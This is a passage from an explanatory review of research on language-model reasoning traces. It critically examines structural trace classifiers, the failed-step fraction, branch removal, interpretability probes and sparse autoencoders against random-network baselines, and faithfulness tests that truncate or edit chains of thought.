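Not all of this gain comes from how the steps connect. The length baseline fits a simple curve to one number, while LCoT2Tree's network also receives a running count of tokens at every node and can fit much more complicated relationships. For the first model in the table, Banfi and colleagues also trained a network on the same node and edge features without letting neighbouring nodes exchange information. It reached 68.4%, which accounts for more than half of the gain over the length baseline. The remaining 2.1 points are hard to distinguish from noise,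 because the two networks' results had standard deviations of about 2 and 4 points across random splits of the data.

A larger problem is that these classifiers compare traces from different questions. Jiang and colleagues found that the trees could be used to distinguish competition mathematics from graduate science 83.5% of the time, while length did no better than guessing. The shape of a trace therefore reveals a lot about the question. Within a single dataset, the classifier may partly be recognising hard questions, just as a rule based on the template would in the example with 200 questions. The programming traces came from only 167 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and the researchers describe splitting the traces, rather than the problems, into training and test sets. If attempts at the same problem ended up in both sets, the classifier could also have learned what traces for particular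 problems look like.

Both groups used a program called GNNExplainer to find which parts of a graph a prediction depended on. Jiang and colleagues identified four patterns behind predictions of failure, including too many branches from one step and jumps straight to a much later step. They counted these patterns in 100 wrong answers, but the patterns could be just as common in right ones. In Banfi and colleagues' data, predictions of success depended more on early planning steps, and predictions of failure on later steps that merged many threads. They point out that this explains the classifier, not the language model, and doesn't establish that the merging steps cause errors. The graph was also little help in locating errors, as a similar network recognised only 7.9% of the steps that a judge model had marked as factually wrong or unsupported.

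### Retrying failed programs with advice

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, applied a similar method to programming and then tried to use their findings. They made harder versions of three sets of coding tasks by chaining up to three programs together, with the output of one feeding into the next. A language model arranged each reasoning trace into a "thought tree", and a simple classifier predicted whether the answer was correct from features of the tree, the length and wording of the trace, and the type of each step. They trained the classifier only on the single-program tasks.

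The classifier's best accuracy was 89%, on QwQ-32B's traces for CRUXEval, where the model has to predict what a short Python function returns. But QwQ answered 83% of those questions correctly, so calling every trace correct would have scored about 83%. For DeepSeek R1, the same rule would have scored about 94%, compared with the classifier's 88%. The evidence is better on SAFIM, where the model fills in a missing block of code. QwQ got about half of the single-program tasks right, and the classifier was right 79% of the time. A version that used only length did much worse on QwQ's traces for the chained SAFIM tasks, so the other features improve the predictions there.

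Long, fragmented traces were more likely to be wrong. Fang and colleagues therefore selected failed attempts whose traces differed from correct ones by about two standard deviations on at least one feature, and reran them with advice added to the prompt. For CRUXEval, the advice was to keep the reasoning concise and "avoid redundant backtracking". On the single-program CRUXEval tasks, R1 then solved 16 of 20 and QwQ solved 42 of 65. The success rate was much lower on harder tasks, and QwQ solved 13 of 332 chains of three SAFIM programs.

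Adding advice is an intervention, but the researchers report no retries without it. A model that solves a question half of the time will fix half of its failures by trying again, and R1 rarely failed these easy tasks. The researchers also retried only failed questions, so accuracy could not go down. To measure the effect of the advice, they would need to retry the same questions with and without it.

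### The fraction of steps that a model abandons

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* deals with question difficulty directly, by comparing different attempts at the same question. The researchers gave ten reasoning models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B, 300 competition mathematics questions from a set called HARP and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own extended reasoning switched off, then converted every trace into a graph and coloured each step as successful or failed. From this they calculated

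failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

If 5 of the 20 steps in a trace belong to abandoned branches, the failed-step fraction is 0.25. A step counts as failed if the model abandoned it, whether or not the step was mistaken. If the model makes a mistake in the second line and continues to a wrong answer without abandoning any steps, the failed-step fraction is zero.

To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers subtracted the question's average from each trace's failed-step fraction, did the same for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated what was left. In this invented example there are four attempts at each of two questions:

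| | Failed-step fraction | Minus the question's mean | Correct | Minus the question's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Hard question | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Across all eight traces, the correlation between the original numbers is −0.47. After the subtraction it is zero, because the correlation existed only because the hard question had more abandoned steps and fewer correct answers. Suppose instead that the wrong attempt at the easy question was the one with a fraction of 0.2, and the right attempt at the hard question was the one with 0.4. The correlation after subtraction would then be −0.82, and difficulty could not explain it.

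The real data resemble this second case. After the subtraction, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Trace length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier work also correlated with accuracy, but less consistently. Claude did better on mathematics when it reviewed more, while most of the other models did worse. The result applies to questions that a model solves some of the time. The researchers left out questions that a model always or never solved, since those contain no differences to explain.

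### What differs between attempts at the same question

Besides difficulty, this comparison rules out the question's topic, its wording and its presence in the training data as explanations. It does not rule out factors that change from one attempt to the next.

The most obvious of these is luck with the first idea. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at one question and finds the right approach immediately in 32 of them. It abandons 10% of its steps in those attempts and gets 24 of them right. In the other 32, it doesn't find the right approach immediately, abandons 40% of its steps and gets 8 right. The failed-step fraction then predicts correctness well within this question, even if the abandoned steps have no effect on anything. The causal order may also be the reverse of the one proposed, with the model backtracking because the attempt is already going badly.

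Some evidence suggests that attempts diverge early. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors start at a few early points where the model is uncertain, then spread through reasoning that remains coherent. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found little or no correlation between the position of the first failed step and correctness. Both findings can be true because the first failed step is the first branch the model gave up, so an early mistake that the model never notices doesn't count as a failed step.

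Traces for the same question also differed in randomness, because nine of the ten models generated them at four "temperatures", settings that control how often a model picks a less likely token. More randomness could lead to both more wandering and more errors. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Claude always ran at the same temperature and its traces showed the same correlation. Comparing only traces generated at the same temperature would show whether randomness explains the correlation in the other nine models.

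Another possibility is that the labels depend on whether the answer is right. Claude labelled complete traces, so it could sometimes have recognised that an answer was wrong. If it then marked more steps as failed, the labelling alone would create a correlation with accuracy. Random labelling errors would instead weaken the correlation. The instructions did not ask Claude to judge correctness, and some wrong traces had no failed steps, so the bias may be small. The researchers checked the labels for review against human judgements and found 90% agreement. They also report that all the graphs compiled without error, which shows that Claude wrote valid code but not that it coloured the right steps. One could test for bias by cutting off the end of each trace so that the labelling model never reads the answer.

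The failed-step fraction also treats leaving a dead end the same as giving up on a good idea. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using puzzles for which a program can check whether a branch could still reach a solution. It compared Qwen3-8B traces of the same length on the same type of puzzle. When a trace abandoned a branch that could still have worked, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high as when it didn't, which is almost no difference. When a trace drew a conclusion that its earlier results ruled out, the odds were 2.9 times as high. This suggests that mistaken steps matter more than abandoned ones, at least in these puzzles. But the comparison is between different questions, so harder puzzles may explain part of the result.

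### Choosing the best of 64 traces

The paper that introduced the failed-step fraction also reports two tests meant to go beyond correlation. In one, each model wrote 64 traces for every problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and for every question in GPQA-Diamond. For each problem, the researchers took the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME, this was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than choosing a trace at random, and it beat choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review. The paper describes the result as causal evidence.

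However, nothing in this test changes a trace. All 64 answers exist before the selection, and each is already right or wrong. In the example above, a random choice from the 64 attempts is right half of the time (32 of 64), while a choice from those with few abandoned steps is right three quarters of the time (24 of 32). The selection gains 25 points even though, by assumption, abandoned steps do no harm. In symbols, the selection measures

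p(correct | the trace has the lowest failed-step fraction of the 64)

and this is a fact about which traces tend to be correct. The causal claim concerns p(correct | do(failed-step fraction = x)), the accuracy if someone made the model abandon more or fewer steps.

The researchers manipulated only the rule for choosing an answer. Their test supports the claim that this rule gives better answers than a random choice, and it shows that the correlation holds on problems they had not used to find it. This is useful in practice, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces, not the problems, and with 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points.

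Other structural scores are useful in the same way. Banfi and colleagues used one to choose among five answers to each question in a set from MMLU-Pro, which raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%. On difficult mathematics questions, Jiang and colleagues reached 66.0% accuracy by taking the best-scoring of ten traces from their 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Taking the most common of the ten answers did much better, at 80.4%, and weighting those votes by the tree score added 2 points.

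Repeating the selection test on HARP shows how much this approach depends on the set of traces. For the Qwen models, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training included these questions. They may be right, but a model that had memorised the answers should do well with little reasoning, so broken or unfinished outputs seem at least as likely an explanation. Either way, being short can't be what makes a trace correct.

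### Removing an abandoned branch

The other test does change the text. The researchers took 80 mathematics traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, all of which had ended in a wrong answer. Claude identified where each failed branch began. They then cut the trace off just after a failed branch and had the model continue from there. In a second condition they removed the branch too, so that the model continued from just before it, and in a third they put a short summary in its place. They did this separately for the first and the last failed branch in each trace, with eight continuations each time and no limit on length. The percentages show how often the continuations reached the right answer:

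| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points in all four comparisons. Each comparison tests this intervention on the same questions and traces, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The model also didn't run out of space after the longer text. The researchers conclude that failed branches bias what the model tries next, even after it has backtracked.

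Summarizing a failed branch helped R1 almost as much as removing it, which suggests that the harm comes from the detailed text and not from knowing that an approach failed. For GPT-oss 120B, a summary gave most of the benefit of removal at the last branch but only 1.5 of the 8.4 points at the first, where even a brief mention of the idea did nearly as much harm as the whole branch. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and neither distraction by long text nor the lasting influence of a wrong idea fits all four rows.

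### What a fair comparison would need

Removing the branch also returns the model to an earlier point in an attempt known to have failed, which alone can raise accuracy. A model given the whole failed trace would nearly always answer incorrectly, while a model given none of it would have its usual chance of success on that question. Accuracy should therefore tend to rise as the researchers delete more from the end of the trace, whatever the deleted text contains.

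A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time. Partway through, half of its attempts are on a promising path that succeeds 70% of the time, and half are on a poor path that succeeds 10% of the time. None of the attempts contain abandoned branches. A researcher collects the attempts that ended wrong, goes back to the point just after the paths divide, and lets the model continue. Three quarters of the failed attempts were on the poor path, so 25% of the continuations succeed. If the researcher instead goes back to before the paths divide, 40% succeed.

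| Attempts the researcher collects | Continue after the paths divide | Continue from before they divide |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that ended wrong | 25% | 40% |
| Only those that ended right | 62.5% | 40% |
| All attempts | 40% | 40% |

The same cut appears to help failed attempts and hurt successful ones, but makes no difference across all attempts, because the attempts were again selected by outcome. The simplest remedy is to choose traces that contain a failed branch, regardless of how they ended. If failed branches do harm, removing them should raise accuracy across that whole group.

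A second control would delete from each trace a stretch of successful steps about as long as the failed branch and at about the same position. If accuracy rose by just as much, returning to an earlier point would explain the gain. The published results contain only a rough substitute for this control. In traces where the last failed branch begins after the first one has ended, the text before the last branch is longer than the text up to the end of the first. If going back were all that mattered, the longer text should lead to lower accuracy. With the longer text, accuracy was slightly higher for R1 (23.75% against 20.89%) and about the same for GPT-oss 120B (27.33% against 28.05%). These results hint at some effect of the branch itself, but the differences are small compared with the reported variation, and some traces may not have their branches in that order.

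The length of the text and the point at which the model takes over also need to match. If the kept branch stops before the model writes that it is giving up, the experiment compares a model partway through a failed approach with one that has not started it. Replacing the branch with neutral text of equal length would test whether its content matters. Such details can reverse a conclusion. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) studied systems in which one stage passes its work to the next. In the main model, replacing a faulty message with a single line seemed not to affect accuracy, but replacing it with filler of the same length as the message lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

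*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that failed reasoning can do harm. It tested eleven models on questions presented either alone or with a wrong solution from an earlier attempt. In both cases the model started its answer from scratch, so it did not return to an earlier point. Adding the wrong solution lowered GPT-oss 20B's accuracy on a set of AIME 2024 problems from 51.9% to 17.5% but did not change Gemini 3 Pro's. Correct solutions generally helped, so the extra length can't be the main reason for the drop. Accuracy usually fell even when the models were told that the solution was wrong.

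A complete wrong solution in the prompt is still different from a branch that the model wrote and then abandoned. An experiment closer to the original claim would take an abandoned branch from one attempt and insert it into another attempt at the same question that has no abandoned branches. For comparison, the researcher would insert relevant but harmless text of the same length. If accuracy fell only after the abandoned branch, luck with the first idea could not explain the drop, because the researcher would have decided which attempts received the branch.

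## Linking written reasoning to activation patterns

Templates and graphs describe the text of a trace, while a mechanistic claim describes what happens inside the model. To connect the two, researchers record the model's activations as it works on a question and look for patterns that accompany the reasoning or the answer. Such patterns are easy to find, and some methods find them even in networks with random weights. Even a real pattern may not influence the answer.

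### Probes, comparisons and sparse autoencoders

A model with 32 layers computes 16,000 vectors for a trace of 500 tokens, one for each token at each layer. Researchers usually study a single position, often the last token before the answer, one layer at a time.

To train a probe, they collect the vectors from many questions and label each one, for instance with 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The simplest probe computes

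score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until high scores go with one label and low scores with the other. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new questions.

They can also run the same question with and without a chain of thought and compare the activations directly, as Yang and colleagues did when they counted active neurons. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the two steps as

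f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each feature has its own direction, stored in W_dec, and adding up the directions of the active features gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the approximation error, and S(f) is a penalty for using many features, weighted by λ. The largest autoencoder in the study had 98,304 features, of which about 44 were active per token on average.

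To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe what those passages have in common. They can then check which features are active when the model being studied reasons in writing and which are active when it answers directly.

The result depends partly on the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues trained several on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in a smaller one with 768. One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information it had missed. When two autoencoders were the same size, 94% of features had a close match.

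Larger autoencoders can also merge features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small autoencoder with separate features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations. Suppose one run of a model involves a blue square and another a blue circle. A researcher using the small autoencoder will find that the runs share the feature for blue, but one using the larger autoencoder will find no shared feature, even though both autoencoders were applied to the same activations.

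### Information that the model carries but doesn't use

Suppose an activation vector consists of two numbers, a and b. Both are 1 on every question whose answer is "yes" and −1 on every other question. The next layer computes the answer from a and ignores b. A probe that reads only b will predict the answer correctly every time. If a researcher sets b to −1 on a "yes" question, the probe's reading changes to "no" but the model still answers "yes". Setting a to −1 would change the answer. More observations can't show which number the model uses, because a and b always agree until someone intervenes.

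Real models have plenty of room in the residual stream for numbers like b, and a written trace makes such numbers more likely to appear there. Once the model has written "so the total is 39", attention can carry the 39 to later positions, where a probe can read it. The probe will read the number equally well whether the model calculated it at that position or copied it from the trace, and even if the model goes on to give a different answer.

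A failed probe is also inconclusive. If a label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, no weighted sum of them will predict it reliably, but the next layer's feed-forward block could still compute it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of influential inputs and methods for finding circuits all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

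The paper adds a demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe also did better than guessing.

Testing many features produces some correlations by chance. If a researcher checks 16,000 features for correlation with correct answers, and none is truly related to correctness, about 800 will pass a 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below about 0.000003. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass.

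Correcting for many comparisons doesn't solve the problem with the probe, because a network with random weights really does contain information about its input. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the trained network with random versions of itself. They train the same kind of probe on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

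With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Comparing probes on trained BERT with probes on random networks measures how much training has added, and this baseline changed the conclusions considerably. Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than the random-network probes at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's part of speech can often be identified from the word itself, and random layers preserve much of that information.

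The researchers also used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The starting vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. So training had taught the model something about geography beyond what its starting vectors contained, although a probe can't show whether the model uses this when it answers questions.

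A control task tests the probe instead of the network. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "dog" and 0 for "run", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so high accuracy means the probe is memorising words. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task is weaker evidence than one that scores 90% and 55%. In a study of reasoning traces, one could give each question an arbitrary label, train a probe to predict it, and test that probe on new attempts at the same questions. If it did well, a probe for correct reasoning might also just be recognising questions. Shuffling the labels is a simpler check that shows what accuracy to expect when there is nothing to learn.

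Sparse autoencoders also need a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced a token's starting vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

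Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply preserve structure already in the text. A feature that responds to one rare word is easy to describe, and it needs no learned computation. An easily described feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a step of reasoning. The trained and random networks did differ on one measurement. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in the random ones.

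Results also depend on the score used. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders on a trained Pythia-1B had slightly better descriptions than those on a random version. The random version did better on a test of whether removing the features for one category damages only that category's probe. The researchers warn that the second comparison may mislead because the probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with.

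### Swapping features between two runs

A random-network baseline can show that training produced a pattern, but only an intervention can show that the pattern affects the answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, intervened on features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. They presented GSM8K questions either alone or after three worked examples with step-by-step solutions, and trained a separate autoencoder for each format. At the last token of the input, in layer 2, they replaced some feature strengths in the question-only run with those from the run with examples. They then measured

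Δ log P = log P(correct answer, after the swap) − log P(correct answer, before)

They chose the features that differed most between the two runs, and as a control they swapped the same number of random features.

In the 2.8B model, the swap usually made the correct answer more probable. In one setting, swapping just two features raised the answer's log-probability by about 3.2, which multiplies its probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. The model could still have got the question wrong, since the probability might have risen from one in a million to only 25 in a million. In the 70M model, the swap didn't reliably help and often hurt.

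So changing these activations affects the larger model's output. But the random features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between runs, so the size of the difference poorly predicted which features matter. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features.

It's also unclear what information the swapped features carry. Only one of the two inputs contained worked examples, so the features might encode that a number should come next, or that the text is about arithmetic. The activations come from the end of the input, so the model has apparently not yet written any reasoning of its own. Swapping in features from a different question would be a useful control. If they helped just as much, the gain would not come from solving this particular problem. Using three examples with answers but no steps would separate the effect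 of the reasoning in the examples from the effect of having examples.

Chen and colleagues also report that chain of thought made the larger model's features easier to interpret. They scored each feature by the correlation between its actual activity and the activity that a language model predicted from a description of the feature. The average was 0.056 with chain of thought and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but both correlations are so close to zero that the descriptions were almost useless for predicting the features' activity.

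### Removing the features that two runs share

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that features from two separately trained autoencoders aren't directly comparable. If Chen and colleagues matched features by their position in the two lists, the mismatch could explain why random features did so well. Wang and colleagues used one autoencoder for both runs at each layer. They tested five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, on GSM8K and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

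In one run the model answered directly, and in the other it answered after its own chain of thought. The researchers listed the features that were active at the answer position in both runs. They then subtracted these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer, with the shared features removed)

Questions with more overlap were only slightly more likely to show a larger fall, which suggests that overlap is not a good sign that the features matter. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

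A separate question is whether the shared features matter more than others within the same run. As controls, the researchers removed random features that were active only in the direct run, and the same number of features chosen purely for being the most active. The table gives averages over all layers for the largest Qwen model and the Llama model, on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on GSM8K:

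| Model and dataset | Shared features | Direct-only features | Fall without shared features | Fall without random direct-only features | Fall without the most active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 51 | 49 | 0.924 | 0.178 | 0.935 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 14 | 5 | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 33 | 67 | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 10 | 8 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

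The result is convincing for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy. Removing about 50 shared features nearly always destroyed the answer, while removing a similar number of other features had much less effect. The comparison is unfair for Llama on the same questions, because the control had only about five direct-only features to remove, compared with 14 shared ones. On GSM8K, where written steps would be expected to matter most, all the effects were small.

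Removing the most active features did almost exactly as much damage as removing the shared ones (last column). A simpler explanation of the result may be that strong features tend to be active in both runs, and that removing them does damage whether or not they have anything to do with the chain of thought. In a control, Wang and colleagues removed direct-only features until the total change was about as large, and this had much less effect on Qwen3-8B's science answers (0.139). The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain the damage in that case, but a feature could still be strong and important without reflecting any reasoning.

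The two runs shared some features on more than 90% of questions. When Wang and colleagues removed only these features from Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Easy, the answer's probability fell by 0.83, compared with 0.88 when they removed all the shared features. Such general features may have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with the reasoning about any one of them. In Qwen3-8B, removing them lowered the probability by only 0.19, compared with 0.97 for all the shared features.

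The researchers also did the reverse: they kept only the shared features and deleted everything else at that position. This restored the answer's probability in all five models. A random selection of the same number of active features restored only 8 to 13% of that probability in Qwen3-8B, but 92 to 94% in Llama. About three quarters of Llama's active features on these questions were shared, so a random selection also consisted mostly of shared features.

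The study therefore shows that some direct answers depend on features that are also active after a chain of thought. It doesn't show that the chain of thought produced those features or describes how the model reached its answer. The researchers tested only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, so that gains in accuracy wouldn't affect the measure. This excludes every question where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are the cases where the chain of thought most clearly had an effect.

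### Where the answer is readable and where changing activations matters

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues compared a probe and an intervention on the same models. They trained 12-layer networks from scratch, each with roughly 85 million weights, on artificial facts about 1,000 entities. The Comparison task required the model to find which of several entities had the highest or lowest value of an attribute, Sorting required it to put the entities in order, and Composition required it to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. For each task, one version of the model learned to give only the answer and another learned to write the intermediate steps first.

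In Comparison, Pengmei and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to read the final answer. In the answer-only model, the probes could not read the answer in the early layers, but it became easier to read towards the end. In the chain-of-thought model, they could read it at every layer. Pengmei and colleagues explain that the trace simplifies the problem once it is in the context. This explanation works only if the probe reads a token after the trace, but they say it reads the final token of the query.

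For the intervention they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They replaced activations with those from a run in which one token of the question was changed, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. In the answer-only models, replacements mattered most in layers 1 to 7 and less in the deeper layers, where the answer was easiest to read with the probe. This is probably because attention had by then moved the information from the question to the position of the answer. Someone who used the probe to find where the model works out the answer would have looked too deep in the network.

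In the chain-of-thought models for Comparison and Sorting, tracing found no clear set of tokens that the answer depended on, even though the probe could decode the answer throughout in Comparison. In Composition, tracing found a clear sequence in the middle and upper layers. The intervention therefore supported a step-by-step account only for Composition.

The lack of an effect doesn't prove that the trace was irrelevant. If the model can get a value either from the trace or from what it has learned about the entity in the question, changing one source may not change the answer. This would fit Comparison, which the answer-only model solved 91% of the time with three new entities. It would also fit Composition, which that model never solved for new entities, so the written steps were probably the only way to reach the answer. It fits Sorting less well, because the answer-only model solved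 it only 18% of the time. Replacing the activations for the question and the trace together would test this explanation, since that should change the answer even if replacing either one alone doesn't.

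## Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A reasoning trace is easier to experiment on than activations because anyone can read and edit it. The researcher changes part of the trace, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes. Removing a failed branch was one version of this test. Others include cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake or a new idea, and having the model regenerate part of the trace.

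Experiments that edit the written reasoning can show whether it affects the answer, but not whether it reports everything that affected the answer, as faithfulness requires.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed an early form of the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its traces averaged about four sentences. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the trace.

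They scored each experiment by how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the places where they had cut or edited. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. The table shows four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
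| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its trace on algebra problems and hardly at all on easy science questions. On LogiQA, the trace barely improved accuracy, yet cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. Presumably the reasoning corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. The gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses its trace.

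Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with strings of dots. The model was no more accurate with the dots than when it answered directly, which suggests that extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of reasoning. But the model had probably never seen such strings in training, so it may not have been able to use the extra computation.

On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion weights was more likely than the large one to change its answer after reasoning. This suggested that more capable models rely less on their traces, but later results don't follow a simple trend. *The illusion of reasoning*, which tested newer models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured how often a single step was necessary for the answer. In mathematics, the figure was 91 to 93% for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper takes this as proof that the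 training objective determines faithfulness. But models from the same company can differ in more than their training objective, and a necessary step may still omit other influences on the answer.

### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

As with ablation, the model may have used a deleted step even if the answer doesn't change, because other steps may contain the same information. In *The illusion of reasoning*, only 1% of the steps Kimi wrote in mathematics were individually necessary. Writing out the reasoning still raised its accuracy by 94 percentage points, so the model needed the trace as a whole.

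The model may also detect the edit and correct it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models were mostly robust to changes in their traces, though the changes affected how efficiently they reasoned. A model that corrects a planted mistake has used the edited text, but someone who compares only the final answers would conclude that it had ignored the edit. Checking whether the continuation gets longer or mentions the mistake would help show whether the model corrected or ignored it.

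*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a trace shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A model might answer 7 × 8 correctly without a trace but still answer 54 if the trace contains "7 × 8 = 54".

Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that most steps had very little causal effect on the answer and a few had a strong one. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step at a time and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer. Neither approach accounts for redundancy between steps. Doing so would require changing several steps together, and a trace of 20 steps has more than a million possible combinations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought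 Reasoning* limits the computation by estimating how each part of a trace affects the parts that follow, and the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

Text edits can also make a step look more important than it is. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared them with activation patching in small Qwen3 models that answered artificial lookup questions. A step passed the patching test only if changing it produced the particular answer that the changed step implied, and about three quarters of steps did. Text editing overstated the steps' causal role in every condition, possibly because the model can see the edited words and respond to them differently than to its own. The paper recommends treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. This is sensible for edits like these, but deleting single steps can understate their importance,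 as the Kimi result shows.

### The route through the trace and the route around it

A question can affect the answer in two ways:

question → trace → answer

question → answer

The model can still read the question when it writes the answer, so information can pass from the question to the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through the reasoning.

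To measure the two routes separately, a researcher can change the question and the trace independently. Let Y(q, t) be the chance that the model gives a certain answer to question q after trace t, and let T(q) be the trace it writes for q. Adding a hint to the question turns q into q′. Then

total effect = Y(q′, T(q′)) − Y(q, T(q))

direct effect = Y(q′, T(q)) − Y(q, T(q))

effect through the trace = Y(q, T(q′)) − Y(q, T(q))

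In an invented example, a hint points to option C, and the model chooses C this often:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 20% | 55% |
| Question with the hint | 30% | 70% |

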